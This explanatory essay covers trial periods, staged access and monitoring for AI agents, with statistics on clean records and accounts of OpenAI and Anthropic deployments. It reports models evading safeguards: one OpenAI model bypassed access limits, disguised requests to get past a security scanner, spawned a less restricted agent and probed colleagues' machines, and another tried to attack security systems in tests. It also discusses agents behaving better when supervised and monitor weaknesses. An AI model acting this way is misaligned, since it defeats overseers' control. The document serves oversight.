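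The gate's weak point is its window of 50 actions, because agents work at different speeds. One agent may take a month to complete them, while another with 200,000 tasks a day, and at least one action in each, takes about 22 seconds. If a customer reports a wrong refund a week later, the agent may have been promoted days earlier. A gate that counts actions therefore also needs a minimum time, long enough for complaints to arrive.

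Sure's gate concerns the organisation more than the agent. *CAGE-1* scores twelve aspects of control, including authority, tool safety and human oversight, from 0 to 4. The high-risk aspects should score at least 3 before an agent does real work, which means that software enforces the rule at the moment of action. A written rule that is not consistently automated scores 2. In one illustrative case, a finance agent prepares a payment of $75,000 although anything above $50,000 needs approval. The test is whether the surrounding system holds the payment back, and Yue's instruction to her email assistant would have failed it.

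Before giving an agent more access, a shop needs to check both the agent's record and the controls that limit it. A good record does not show that the controls work, because an agent that never attempts a forbidden payment never tests them. The agent can also make bad decisions that working controls do not prevent, such as repeatedly refusing honest customers while staying within its spending limit.

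### How many failures a small stage prevents

Suppose an agent at full release handles 200,000 tasks a day and fails once in 10,000, or 20 times a day. If it is given a random 1% of those tasks, it handles 2,000 a day and fails once every five days on average. Customers need time to complain and staff need time to investigate, so suppose the company recognises the problem three days after the first failure. During those three days, the agent would fail about 60 more times at full release, compared with an average of 0.6 times at 1%.

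The number of further failures is *N* × *s* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of tasks a day, *s* the agent's share of them, *p* the chance of failure on each task and *d* the delay in days. If the delay stays the same, halving the share halves the number of further failures. A company can use the formula to choose its first stage. If it will accept three further failures on these assumptions, it can start at 5%, since 60 × 0.05 = 3. It does not know *p* in advance, so it has to assume the worst rate it considers plausible.

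The saving depends on the three-day delay, which is assumed to begin after one failure. Often one failure isn't enough, because a single wrong refund looks like a slip and staff may see a pattern only after the tenth.

| | Full release | 1% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 a day | 1 every 5 days |
| Further failures if recognition takes 3 days after the first | 60 | 0.6 |
| Failures before recognition if it takes 10 | 10 | 10 |
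| Average time until the tenth failure | Half a day | 50 days |
| Further failures if switching the agent off takes one more day | 20 | 0.2 |

If staff need ten failures to recognize a problem, ten customers suffer whether the agent is at full release or at 1%. At 1%, the failures are spread over more time, so staff can react before many more follow. For example, if full release causes 20 failures a day and staff need a day to switch the agent off after the tenth failure, the total is 30 at full release and about 10 at 1%.

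A fault that shows up slowly can also go unrecognized during a trial. In a two-week trial with 1% of the work, the company would see about three failures, might dismiss each as an isolated mistake, and could then give the agent all of the work without fixing the fault. It can reduce this risk by investigating the first serious failure as if it were part of a pattern. A longer trial also helps, but 50 days is a long time to keep one version unchanged.

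### When the early stage leaves out the danger

In the examples so far, the agent in the small stage could do everything it would do later, but many early stages withhold the dangerous actions. In AWS's probation, the agent sees two tools and may only read and list, so 50 good actions show only that it looks things up well. Its score then qualifies it for write operations, which it has never used in live work. Likewise, a refund agent that has answered 50,000 questions about delivery dates has never had to decide whether to pay a doubtful claim.

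An approval stage gives better evidence because the agent proposes each payment and a manager decides whether to make it, so the record contains the agent's own choices about the dangerous tool. This still differs from unsupervised work in two ways. The manager stops the bad payments, so nobody learns what the agent would have done after making one. Also, if the agent's instructions mention that a manager checks every payment, it may forward to the manager borderline claims that it ought to refuse when it works alone.

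Another approach is to let the agent use the tool but limit the harm it can cause. The shop can set a refund limit of $5, and an email assistant can have a delete command that only moves messages to a recoverable folder. The agent still makes real decisions with real customers. But a hundred sound decisions about $5 refunds are weak evidence of how it would handle a $900 claim, because a swindler has far more reason to prepare a convincing story for the larger amount.

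Testers can also simulate a dangerous opportunity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and checked, in a simulated environment, whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These results are evidence of how a model would respond to a dangerous opportunity, gathered before it has a real one, though the evidence is weaker if the model recognised the simulation.

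Since each substitute leaves something out, the first live use of a dangerous tool should count as a new stage, limited to a small share of cases. If the agent already answers all 200,000 enquiries a day, the shop can let it use the payment tool for 1% of them and have it answer the rest as before. The agent keeps its record on enquiries but has to build a new one for payments.

### How OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra

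OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its safeguards included an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

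OpenAI then gave customers access in groups. Some cybersecurity customers got it first, on September 3, and other paying customers were to follow, but users of the free tier and the cheapest paid plan were to get no access (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). A day later, OpenAI extended access to business customers and to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). It planned a slower schedule for the most advanced cybersecurity work, opening it first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people doing defensive work.

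The separate schedule is a sensible way to handle a dangerous tool, since an accountant can use Astra for spreadsheets while only a few testers use its full ability to attack computers. But choosing customers mainly protects against misuse. OpenAI relies more on training and monitoring to guard against faults in the model itself. The monitoring covers all outside use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface ends.

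OpenAI extended access from the first customers to the next group after one day, which is too short to learn about a fault that takes three days to recognise. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview gives a measured condition for that step. The main check seems to have come before the first customer got access, when OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". After that, access appears to have widened more on a schedule than through further checks.

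Customers can add their own stages. OpenAI lets companies restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, manage uploads and downloads, and set confirmation policies. A shop could confine the agent to its order system for a month, even though OpenAI had already opened the model to every business customer.

### Gates that open without a person

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, has asked companies whether they let automated checks decide if a change goes live. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either let automated evaluations alone approve some production changes or were building systems to permit this within a year. The figure was 75% in July.

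The 56% includes 24% that were still working towards allowing such changes. Only 32% already allowed them, for specific low-risk agents or changes. A further 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

The fall may be partly or wholly due to who answered. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, although the approval figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, such a large jump that the two samples may have differed in makeup. In an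 earlier survey, reprinted by Machine Learning Times, two-thirds allowed automated approval or were working towards it, so the figure does not follow a steady trend.

VentureBeat has also described the practice in two ways. Plumb describes agents deploying code or system changes without human approval, while the reprinted article refers to deploying changes to the agents themselves. In the refund shop, the first would let an agent change the payment system, and the second would let a new version of the agent start work. A manager might well accept one and refuse the other.

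In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents or other language-model features before release reported that at least one had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers in the past 12 months. The survey did not establish how many releases went well, so the figure does not show how often the tests miss a fault. But an automated gate that relied only on those tests would have approved each of the releases that failed.

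## Trial periods, and what a clean record proves

A trial period has a fixed end, whereas a stage of access can continue until somebody changes it. Before the trial starts, the company sets a limit, such as six weeks or 3,000 tasks, and writes down what the agent must achieve. During the trial, people check the agent's work more closely than they plan to later, and at the end someone decides what to do with the agent.

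Demonstrations, some pilots and canary releases can look much like trials from outside. In a demonstration, the seller usually chooses the tasks and knows how they will turn out. Some pilots have a time limit and plenty of supervision, but nobody intends to stop them. An October 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, warns companies about both. It recommends that pilots produce evidence "rather than merely build momentum toward full deployment" and that full use never follow automatically. Engineers use a canary release to compare a new version with an old one that already does the job, while a trial is for deciding whether the agent should have the job at all. A company can still run a trial by giving the agent a small share of the work, as in a canary release.

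The criteria have to be set before the trial because almost any record looks acceptable under some way of counting. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 requests, passes 400 difficult ones to staff and mishandles six of the other 600. Its failure rate is 0.6% of all requests or 1% of those it handled itself. Both figures are correct, but a manager who chooses between them afterwards will be tempted to pick the lower one. Mondaq therefore advises companies to agree with the supplier beforehand on who will judge the agent, against what baseline and over what period, and on how to treat excluded or failed transactions. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on qualifying agents for use in companies, selects its thresholds on one set of benchmark cases and freezes them before scoring the systems on 375 others.

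### What probation does for people

Mondaq suggests using a pilot to vet an agent as a company would vet a job candidate, because the company needs to know more than whether the agent's answers are accurate and fast. Employers use probation to screen new staff, motivate them and give them time to learn the job. An agent on trial is like a new employee in only some of these respects.

Part of the screening happens before anyone starts work. Loh (1994), in *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, used a 1982 survey of American employers and found that people who accepted jobs with probation tended to be more efficient, and less likely to quit, than people who took jobs without it. His explanation is that workers who doubt they will last do not apply. An agent doesn't choose whether to apply, although its seller might decline a trial with strict terms. Apart from that, the shop has to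 learn everything by watching the agent work.

The evidence on motivation is more striking. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, studied 858 people who joined a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will for their first 12 weeks, and after that Italian law strongly protected them from dismissal. The researchers counted each worker's sick days in each week of the first year. Workers missed 0.68% of their working time during probation and 1.50% afterwards. Over a year of 260 working days, those rates amount to about 1.8 and 3.9 days.

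The same 858 people appear in all 52 weeks, so a change in who worked there cannot explain the rise. The rise also remained after Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, allowed for the season, workers' personal characteristics, differences between branches and a steady trend over time. They point out that if new staff were gradually learning how much absence their colleagues tolerate, the rise should be smooth, but they found a jump, particularly among men.

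An earlier German study supports the same conclusion with weaker data. *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods* (Riphahn and Thalmaier, 1999) used 799 survey records of people in their first year of a job. Probation typically lasts six months. Among people five or six months into the job, 29% had missed at least one day, compared with 43% of those seven or eight months in. Some increase is natural, because people who have been in a job longer have had more time to fall ill, and the increase in the full sample was not statistically significant. Among white-collar workers in the public sector, the increase was significant and much larger, from 29% to 75%, but those two figures come from 17 and 20 people.

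Sick leave is an imperfect measure of how well someone works. Ichino and Riphahn note that people who come in ill may infect their colleagues, so some of the low absence during probation may not have benefited the bank. The bank study is still good evidence that a trial can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An employer who assumed that absence would stay at the level of the first 12 weeks would have expected less than half the absence that followed.

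Teaching is the least certain of the three functions, even for people. New Zealand allows employers to hire on 90-day trials, and research cited in Victoria University of Wellington's *Research looks at impact of 90-day trial period legislation* found that workers on these trials were less likely to receive employer-paid training than people who went straight into permanent jobs. Sin and Chappell (2020), in *The effect of trial periods in employment on firm hiring behavior*, found that the policy had little effect on the number of hires or on the hiring of jobseekers of unknown quality.

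Teaching an agent during its trial conflicts with screening it. Staff can improve a refund agent by rewriting its instructions, but each rewrite makes a new version. If they change the instructions on the evening of day 12 of a 15-day trial, only the last three days of the record cover the version that the shop is about to keep. Retraining also raises the question of whether to repeat the whole trial. A shop can avoid the conflict by making its corrections in a practice period before the trial record begins.

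### Behaviour that changes when the trial ends

The bank's new staff had a reason to be careful, because they wanted to keep their jobs. The prospect of withdrawal does not change a refund agent's weights, but the agent can still behave differently on trial, whether or not it fears being withdrawn. Its output depends on its input text, and that text may stop mentioning a manager who approves payments once the trial ends.

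The change could make the agent stricter if it can no longer leave borderline claims to a manager. Or the agent might follow every rule while it sees signs of supervision and take shortcuts later, much as evaluation awareness can make a model behave well in a test. The bank data concern people, so they are not evidence that agents do this, but they are a reason for an employer to allow for the possibility.

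If an agent does behave better when it recognises supervision, a longer trial may not help. An agent that always recognises supervision, and behaves perfectly when it does, will complete 30,000 supervised tasks without a fault. A reliable agent would do the same, so nobody could tell the two apart from their trial records.

The bank's workers could know in advance when they would gain protection, because Italian law fixed the date. A shop, unlike the bank, need not tell its agent when the trial ends. It can keep the instructions, tools and confirmation messages the same afterwards, and have the software hold a random share of payments for checking both during the trial and after it.

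A trial can also measure whether the agent makes more mistakes when it isn't told that its work will be checked. Staff could add a notice to the instructions for a randomly chosen half of the tasks, saying that a manager will approve the payment, while still checking every payment in both halves before any money moves. If the agent makes three mistakes in 3,000 tasks with the notice and 30 in 3,000 without it, its supervised record is a poor guide to its unsupervised work. The comparison fails if the agent can tell from some other clue that staff are checking everything.

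### How much a clean record rules out

An agent that fails on each task independently with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of a clean record over *n* tasks. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit.

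| Tasks, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that an agent failing once in 100 gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically none |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Practically none |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do, applies the calculation to its own rule that an agent earns more freedom after ten clean approvals. It acknowledges that the number ten "was chosen rather than derived" and that ten clean approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

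Baqar and colleagues require 100 deployments without a policy violation before an agent gets full autonomy. An agent that passes may still violate policy in nearly 3% of its deployments, and one that violates policy in 1% of them has a 37% chance of passing. The researchers also require 95% of the deployments to succeed. By the same standard of proof, an agent that succeeds in exactly 95 of 100 might have a true failure rate of about 10%.

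Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A shop with 2,000 requests a day could reach that number in 15 days if the agent handled every request, or in 1,500 days if it handled 1%. Even with that record, the agent could still fail almost 20 times a day at a company with 200,000 daily tasks.

A strict gate can also reject agents that are better than it requires. An agent that fails once in 30,000 tasks is three times as reliable as the standard of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. A company can allow for this by permitting a few failures in a longer trial. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs in simulation, requires 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail, for a failure limit of 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence and a limit of one in 10,000, the corresponding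 numbers are about 30,000, 47,000 and 63,000.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The chance that the agent is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what sort of agents enter trials. Suppose nine out of ten candidates fail on average once in 100 tasks and the tenth fails once in 10,000. After a trial of 100 tasks, about 77% of the agents with clean records would be of the worse sort.

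For the same reason, one record can support several estimates. After ten clean runs, the observed failure rate is zero. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also calculates the chance that the eleventh run fails, assuming every failure rate was equally likely at the start, and gets 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The 25.9% is the most cautious of the three figures, and it suits a gate best because it does not depend on prior beliefs about the failure rate.

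### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if the tasks are independent, later work resembles the trial and people notice the failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives more elaborate limits for agents that work in many steps, but warns that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. The main risk it identifies is that people will present the limits as unconditional claims of safety.

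Tasks are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose the 30,000 tasks consist of 300 batches of 100 near-identical requests, perhaps because a late delivery brings 100 similar complaints at once. If the agent handles each batch either entirely correctly or entirely wrongly, the shop has seen only 300 independent cases. The upper limit is then 1% of batches instead of 0.01% of tasks. In practice, the effective number of independent cases usually falls between 300 and 30,000. An agent's memory can also link tasks, since one mistaken note may affect every later case that draws on it. Pooling the work of many copies of one agent creates the same problem on a larger scale.

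The trial may also contain too little of the work that matters later. If 300 of the 30,000 tasks were warranty disputes, and the agent handled all of them well, its failure rate on disputes could still be 1%. If disputes then grew to a fifth of its work, they alone could bring the overall failure rate to 0.2%, or one in 500. The shop can set a minimum number of trial tasks for each important kind of work, although that makes the trial longer.

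The trial also differs from what follows in how closely the agent is supervised. If a manager rejects 40 of the agent's 1,000 proposed refunds and correctly pays the other 960, the shop's accounts will show no errors, but the agent was wrong 4% of the time. A rule based only on a run of approvals has the same defect. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* puts it, a clean run may then be "evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". The shop should count every rejected proposal against the agent. *READY or Not* similarly separates the system's success from that of human reviewers. Its statistical limit covers the cases the system handled itself, and the total includes the reviewers' success only as an assumption.

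Reviewers also miss failures. If they notice a fraction *c* of them, a clean record of *n* tasks puts an upper limit of about 3/(*n* × *c*) on the failure rate. If reviewers notice one failure in ten, 30,000 apparently clean tasks rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000. Mondaq observes that measuring reviewers' catch rates may matter as much as measuring the agent's errors. One way to measure a catch rate is to plant known mistakes in the work and count how many the reviewers find. This probably overstates the rate, because people tend to plant mistakes they know how to recognise.

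Late complaints also reduce the number of tasks that can count as clean. If complaints can take up to a week to arrive, only the first eight days' work is old enough to count on the last day of a 15-day trial. At 2,000 tasks a day, that is 16,000 tasks instead of 30,000.

### Rare failures that cost a great deal

Counting failures ignores how much each one costs. Suppose agent A makes a $5 mistake once in 100 tasks, while agent B makes a $10,000 mistake once in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, A loses $500 on average and B loses $10,000. In a trial of 300 tasks, A has only a 5% chance of a clean record and B has a 97% chance. A business that keeps whichever agent has the cleaner record will usually keep the one that loses 20 times as much money.

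The criteria therefore need to separate failures by how much harm they do. Mondaq recommends distinguishing problems that the supplier may fix and retest from events that pause or end the pilot. A shop testing a refund agent might tolerate clumsy wording in 2% of letters but stop the trial after a single payment of more than $100 to the wrong person. Such a rule limits the damage after a serious failure, but it doesn't make a short trial better evidence that no such failure will happen.

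Developers of self-driving cars have faced an extreme version of this problem. *Certified Control* (2021) takes one death per 100 million miles as the human rate, and cites an estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. The rule of three gives a similar figure, 300 million miles. Waymo, which had one of the longest records, claimed 20 million at the time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that uncertainty about the cars' safety is a reason not to deploy them at large scale, even though only large-scale use can resolve it.

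A partial solution is to predict only a limited period ahead at each stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which developers estimate the chance of completing that period without a failure, widen use in stages, and revise the estimate as safe operation accumulates. If a developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean tasks the chance that the next 300 will also be clean is 91%, and the chance that the next 3,000 will be is 50%. A company that makes each new stage a tenth as long as the record so far would face about a 9% risk of at least one failure in each stage, even as the stages grow.

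Confidence bootstrapping uses more cautious starting beliefs than this example, and it can account for experience with similar earlier systems. But a 9% risk is acceptable for a wrong $20 refund and unacceptable for a death. For the most serious failures, a company has to rely mostly on software limits that prevent the action, because no practical trial can show that the agent would never attempt it.

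### Looking at the record and stopping at a good moment

The rule of three also assumes that the shop chose the number of tasks in advance. In practice, managers look at the record every week and may end the trial when the record happens to look good.

A rule that promotes an agent after a clean streak will eventually promote almost any agent if the trial can run long enough. Suppose an agent moves up after completing 100 tasks in a row without a violation, and each violation resets the count to zero. An agent that breaks the rules in 1% of tasks will reach that streak after 173 tasks on average, and one that breaks them in 5% of tasks will reach it after about 3,360.

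A more careful rule can fail in the same way. Say the shop wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, with a 5% chance of being wrong. A fixed trial could approve the agent after 299 tasks with no failures, after 473 with at most one, after 628 with at most two, or after 773 with at most three. Each test is valid by itself. But if the shop checks at all four points and approves the agent the first time it passes, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% gets through about 11% of the time, because it has four chances to pass by luck.

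Sequential tests solve this problem by accounting for repeated checks from the start. In one simple design, the shop keeps a running score that compares two possibilities, a bad agent that fails once in 100 tasks and a good one that fails once in 1,000. The score starts at 1. A clean task is slightly more likely with the good agent, so it multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure is ten times as likely with the bad agent, so it divides the score by 10. The shop approves the agent if the score ever reaches 20.

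For the bad agent, the average score after the next task equals the score before it (0.99 × 1.00909 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1). The agent is like a gambler who enters a fair game with $1. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the chance of wrongly approving the agent is at most 5%, even if managers check the score after every task and stop the trial whenever they like.

This test makes the trial somewhat longer. An agent with a perfect record needs 332 tasks instead of 299, and after each failure the score takes about 254 clean tasks to recover. The shop can also set a low score at which it withdraws the agent, so that a trial that is going badly ends early for customers. The test still assumes that tasks are independent, that later work is similar, and that people notice failures.

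*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same family of methods to a different quantity, the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The method gives an upper limit on this probability after every case, and with high probability the true value never exceeds any of these limits. Testers may stop as soon as the limit falls below a threshold set beforehand. The paper is about tests before release, but a shop could use the method in a trial if its requests arrive as a random sample from a stable mix. The shop would need a separate limit for familiar failures, because this one does not cover repeats of a known mistake, such as paying the same wrong customer every morning.

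Choosing among several options after the trial also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. A shop that wants to restrict its agent might compare ten rules, such as letting it handle only refunds under $20, or only cases where it reports high confidence. If all ten rules are inadequate and each has an independent 5% chance of looking good enough, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

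*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a procedure that allows for this. Experts check a sample of answers from pilot tasks. The procedure then tests together all the candidate rules for releasing answers without review, and selects the passing rule that leaves the most work to the AI system. The organisation decides in advance the highest error rate it will accept among the released answers, and the highest acceptable chance of selecting a rule that exceeds that rate. Experts have to judge answers that each rule would release, because a good record on easy cases is weak evidence about a rule that also releases hard ones. If no rule passes, the shop can keep a manager's approval on every payment or withdraw the agent.

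## Monitoring an agent during and after a trial

A trial record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Customers report some of them, but the refund shop has to look for the rest. Which ones it finds depends on whether it checks single actions, reads whole trajectories, or watches totals across many tasks.

### Actions, trajectories and totals

A check on single actions compares each step with a rule, ideally before the step takes effect. Suppose the agent is about to send a $40 refund to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. Software can compare the account with the order and stop the payment. Someone who reads the trajectory to see whether the agent handled the case sensibly may miss the error, because the conversation is polite and the customer does deserve a refund. Someone who checks the day's total may miss it too, because the total changes by only $40.

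This check does not catch an agent that settles a $900 claim with nine payments of $100. Each payment is within the amount the agent may pay without a manager's approval, and the day's total looks normal for a shop with 2,000 requests a day. The fault is visible in the trajectory, which shows nine payments for one claim.

Other faults appear only in totals. A new version might refuse 6% of claims where the old one refused 5%, because it applies the policy on late claims a little more strictly. Each refusal is defensible and no single trajectory shows a fault, so the shop will see the change only if it counts refusals. Customer satisfaction would be the wrong measure, because it would rise if the agent paid every claim. User approval was likewise the wrong measure for OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users.

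Even a check on single actions can fail if it covers only the wording of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that Claude Code's automatic approval allowed. In one, the user had asked the agent to run a deployment program, which also overwrote a source code file. In the other, a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables. The paper's method runs the command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of its effects. In the second task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which led the approver to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the necessary part. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. The method works for files and databases, which software can copy, but a sandbox can't show how a customer will react to a letter.

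Trajectories take much more reading. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and that an early misunderstanding may not cause visible trouble until many steps later. Few companies could pay people to read all of that, so a second model has to do most of the reading. Huo and colleagues also observe that developers who inspect trajectories while fixing faults rarely turn what they learn into automatic checks.

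### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI described its staff's use of a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When something blocked their way, earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. The company's existing evaluations had not captured this behavior.

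In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub. It spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and then made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

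In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised what the scanner was looking for. It stated in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable by itself even though nobody would have approved the outcome. The scanner checked one action at a time rather than the whole trajectory, which contained the evidence of what the model was trying to do.

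OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, having found that its models became worse at this as tasks grew longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, and can pause the session and alert the user if the model seems to be bypassing a limit. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
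- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the monitor's interventions.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job required. In another, it searched its user's other machines for a missing resource, and tried and failed to enter some machines belonging to other employees. It also issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated that case by what happened rather than by what the command would have done, the rating understates how serious the miss was.

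After these tests, OpenAI restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious and was now adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

OpenAI is reporting on itself here, and it doesn't state how many cases it replayed, what share the safeguards caught, how often the monitor raised false alarms, or how much work the model has done since. It acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, so some of the improvement could be chance. The replay also used faults that the designers had already studied, which should be easier to catch than new ones. The account is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the new monitor works. The improvement it reports also concerns only this model, not the OpenAI agents behind that summer's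 break-in at another company.

### What users do as they gain experience

The people who use an agent also monitor it, and how they do so changes over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this with two kinds of data. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. These agents do many kinds of work, but Anthropic could see each call only in isolation. The second came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. A Claude model classified much of the data, including users' reasons for interrupting the agent.

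*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records that Claude Code could read files by default but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. Users could also switch to full auto-approval, which let the agent continue without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

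More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as users learning a better way to supervise. New users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, found that they corrected the agent after about 46% of prompts, and did so even when they left all the programming to it.

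The same figures could also mean that users relax before the evidence warrants it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the data by stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and the interruption rate leaves out those refusals. If 9% of turns now have an interruption but nobody refuses anything at a prompt, total supervision may have fallen. Users can also trust an agent too soon because nothing has gone wrong so far. By the rule of three, 750 sessions without a serious fault are still compatible with a serious fault in one of every 250.

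Users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching something harmful. In Anthropic's classification, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

The data have other limits. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people discovering the setting. The sessions come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Privacy constraints also prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data to check the model's classifications.

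To decide between the two interpretations, a researcher would need to know what share of harmful actions users stop. That share should rise with experience if users learn to supervise and fall if they relax. Interruption counts alone don't reveal it, because nobody knows how many harmful actions the agents attempted. A better study would plant a known number of harmless imitations of such actions in the same people's early and later sessions, both with step-by-step approval and with auto-approval.

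Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. At some point, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

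This is fairly strong evidence that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. However, it comes from the company that was promoting auto mode, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. The experiment also covered one session per person instead of several months, and measured refusals at prompts instead of interruptions, so it doesn't show whether experienced users are worse supervisors than new ones. It does suggest that a user who stops approving every step gives up less protection than one might expect, because step-by-step approval caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

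People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, users refused 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of the gap must come from routine commands that nobody needs to refuse. Still, the refund shop may learn more by asking its manager about a few doubtful claims than about every payment.

A manager who pays attention can still be swayed by the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had the agent favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, when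 the agent argued against a preference an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But a manager who approves a refund after reading the agent's case for it may not be giving an independent opinion.

### How sensitive to make an alarm

A more sensitive alarm catches more faults but also stops more good work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both effects. In the system it describes, a quick filter first checks commands and other potentially harmful actions, and is set to flag an action when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

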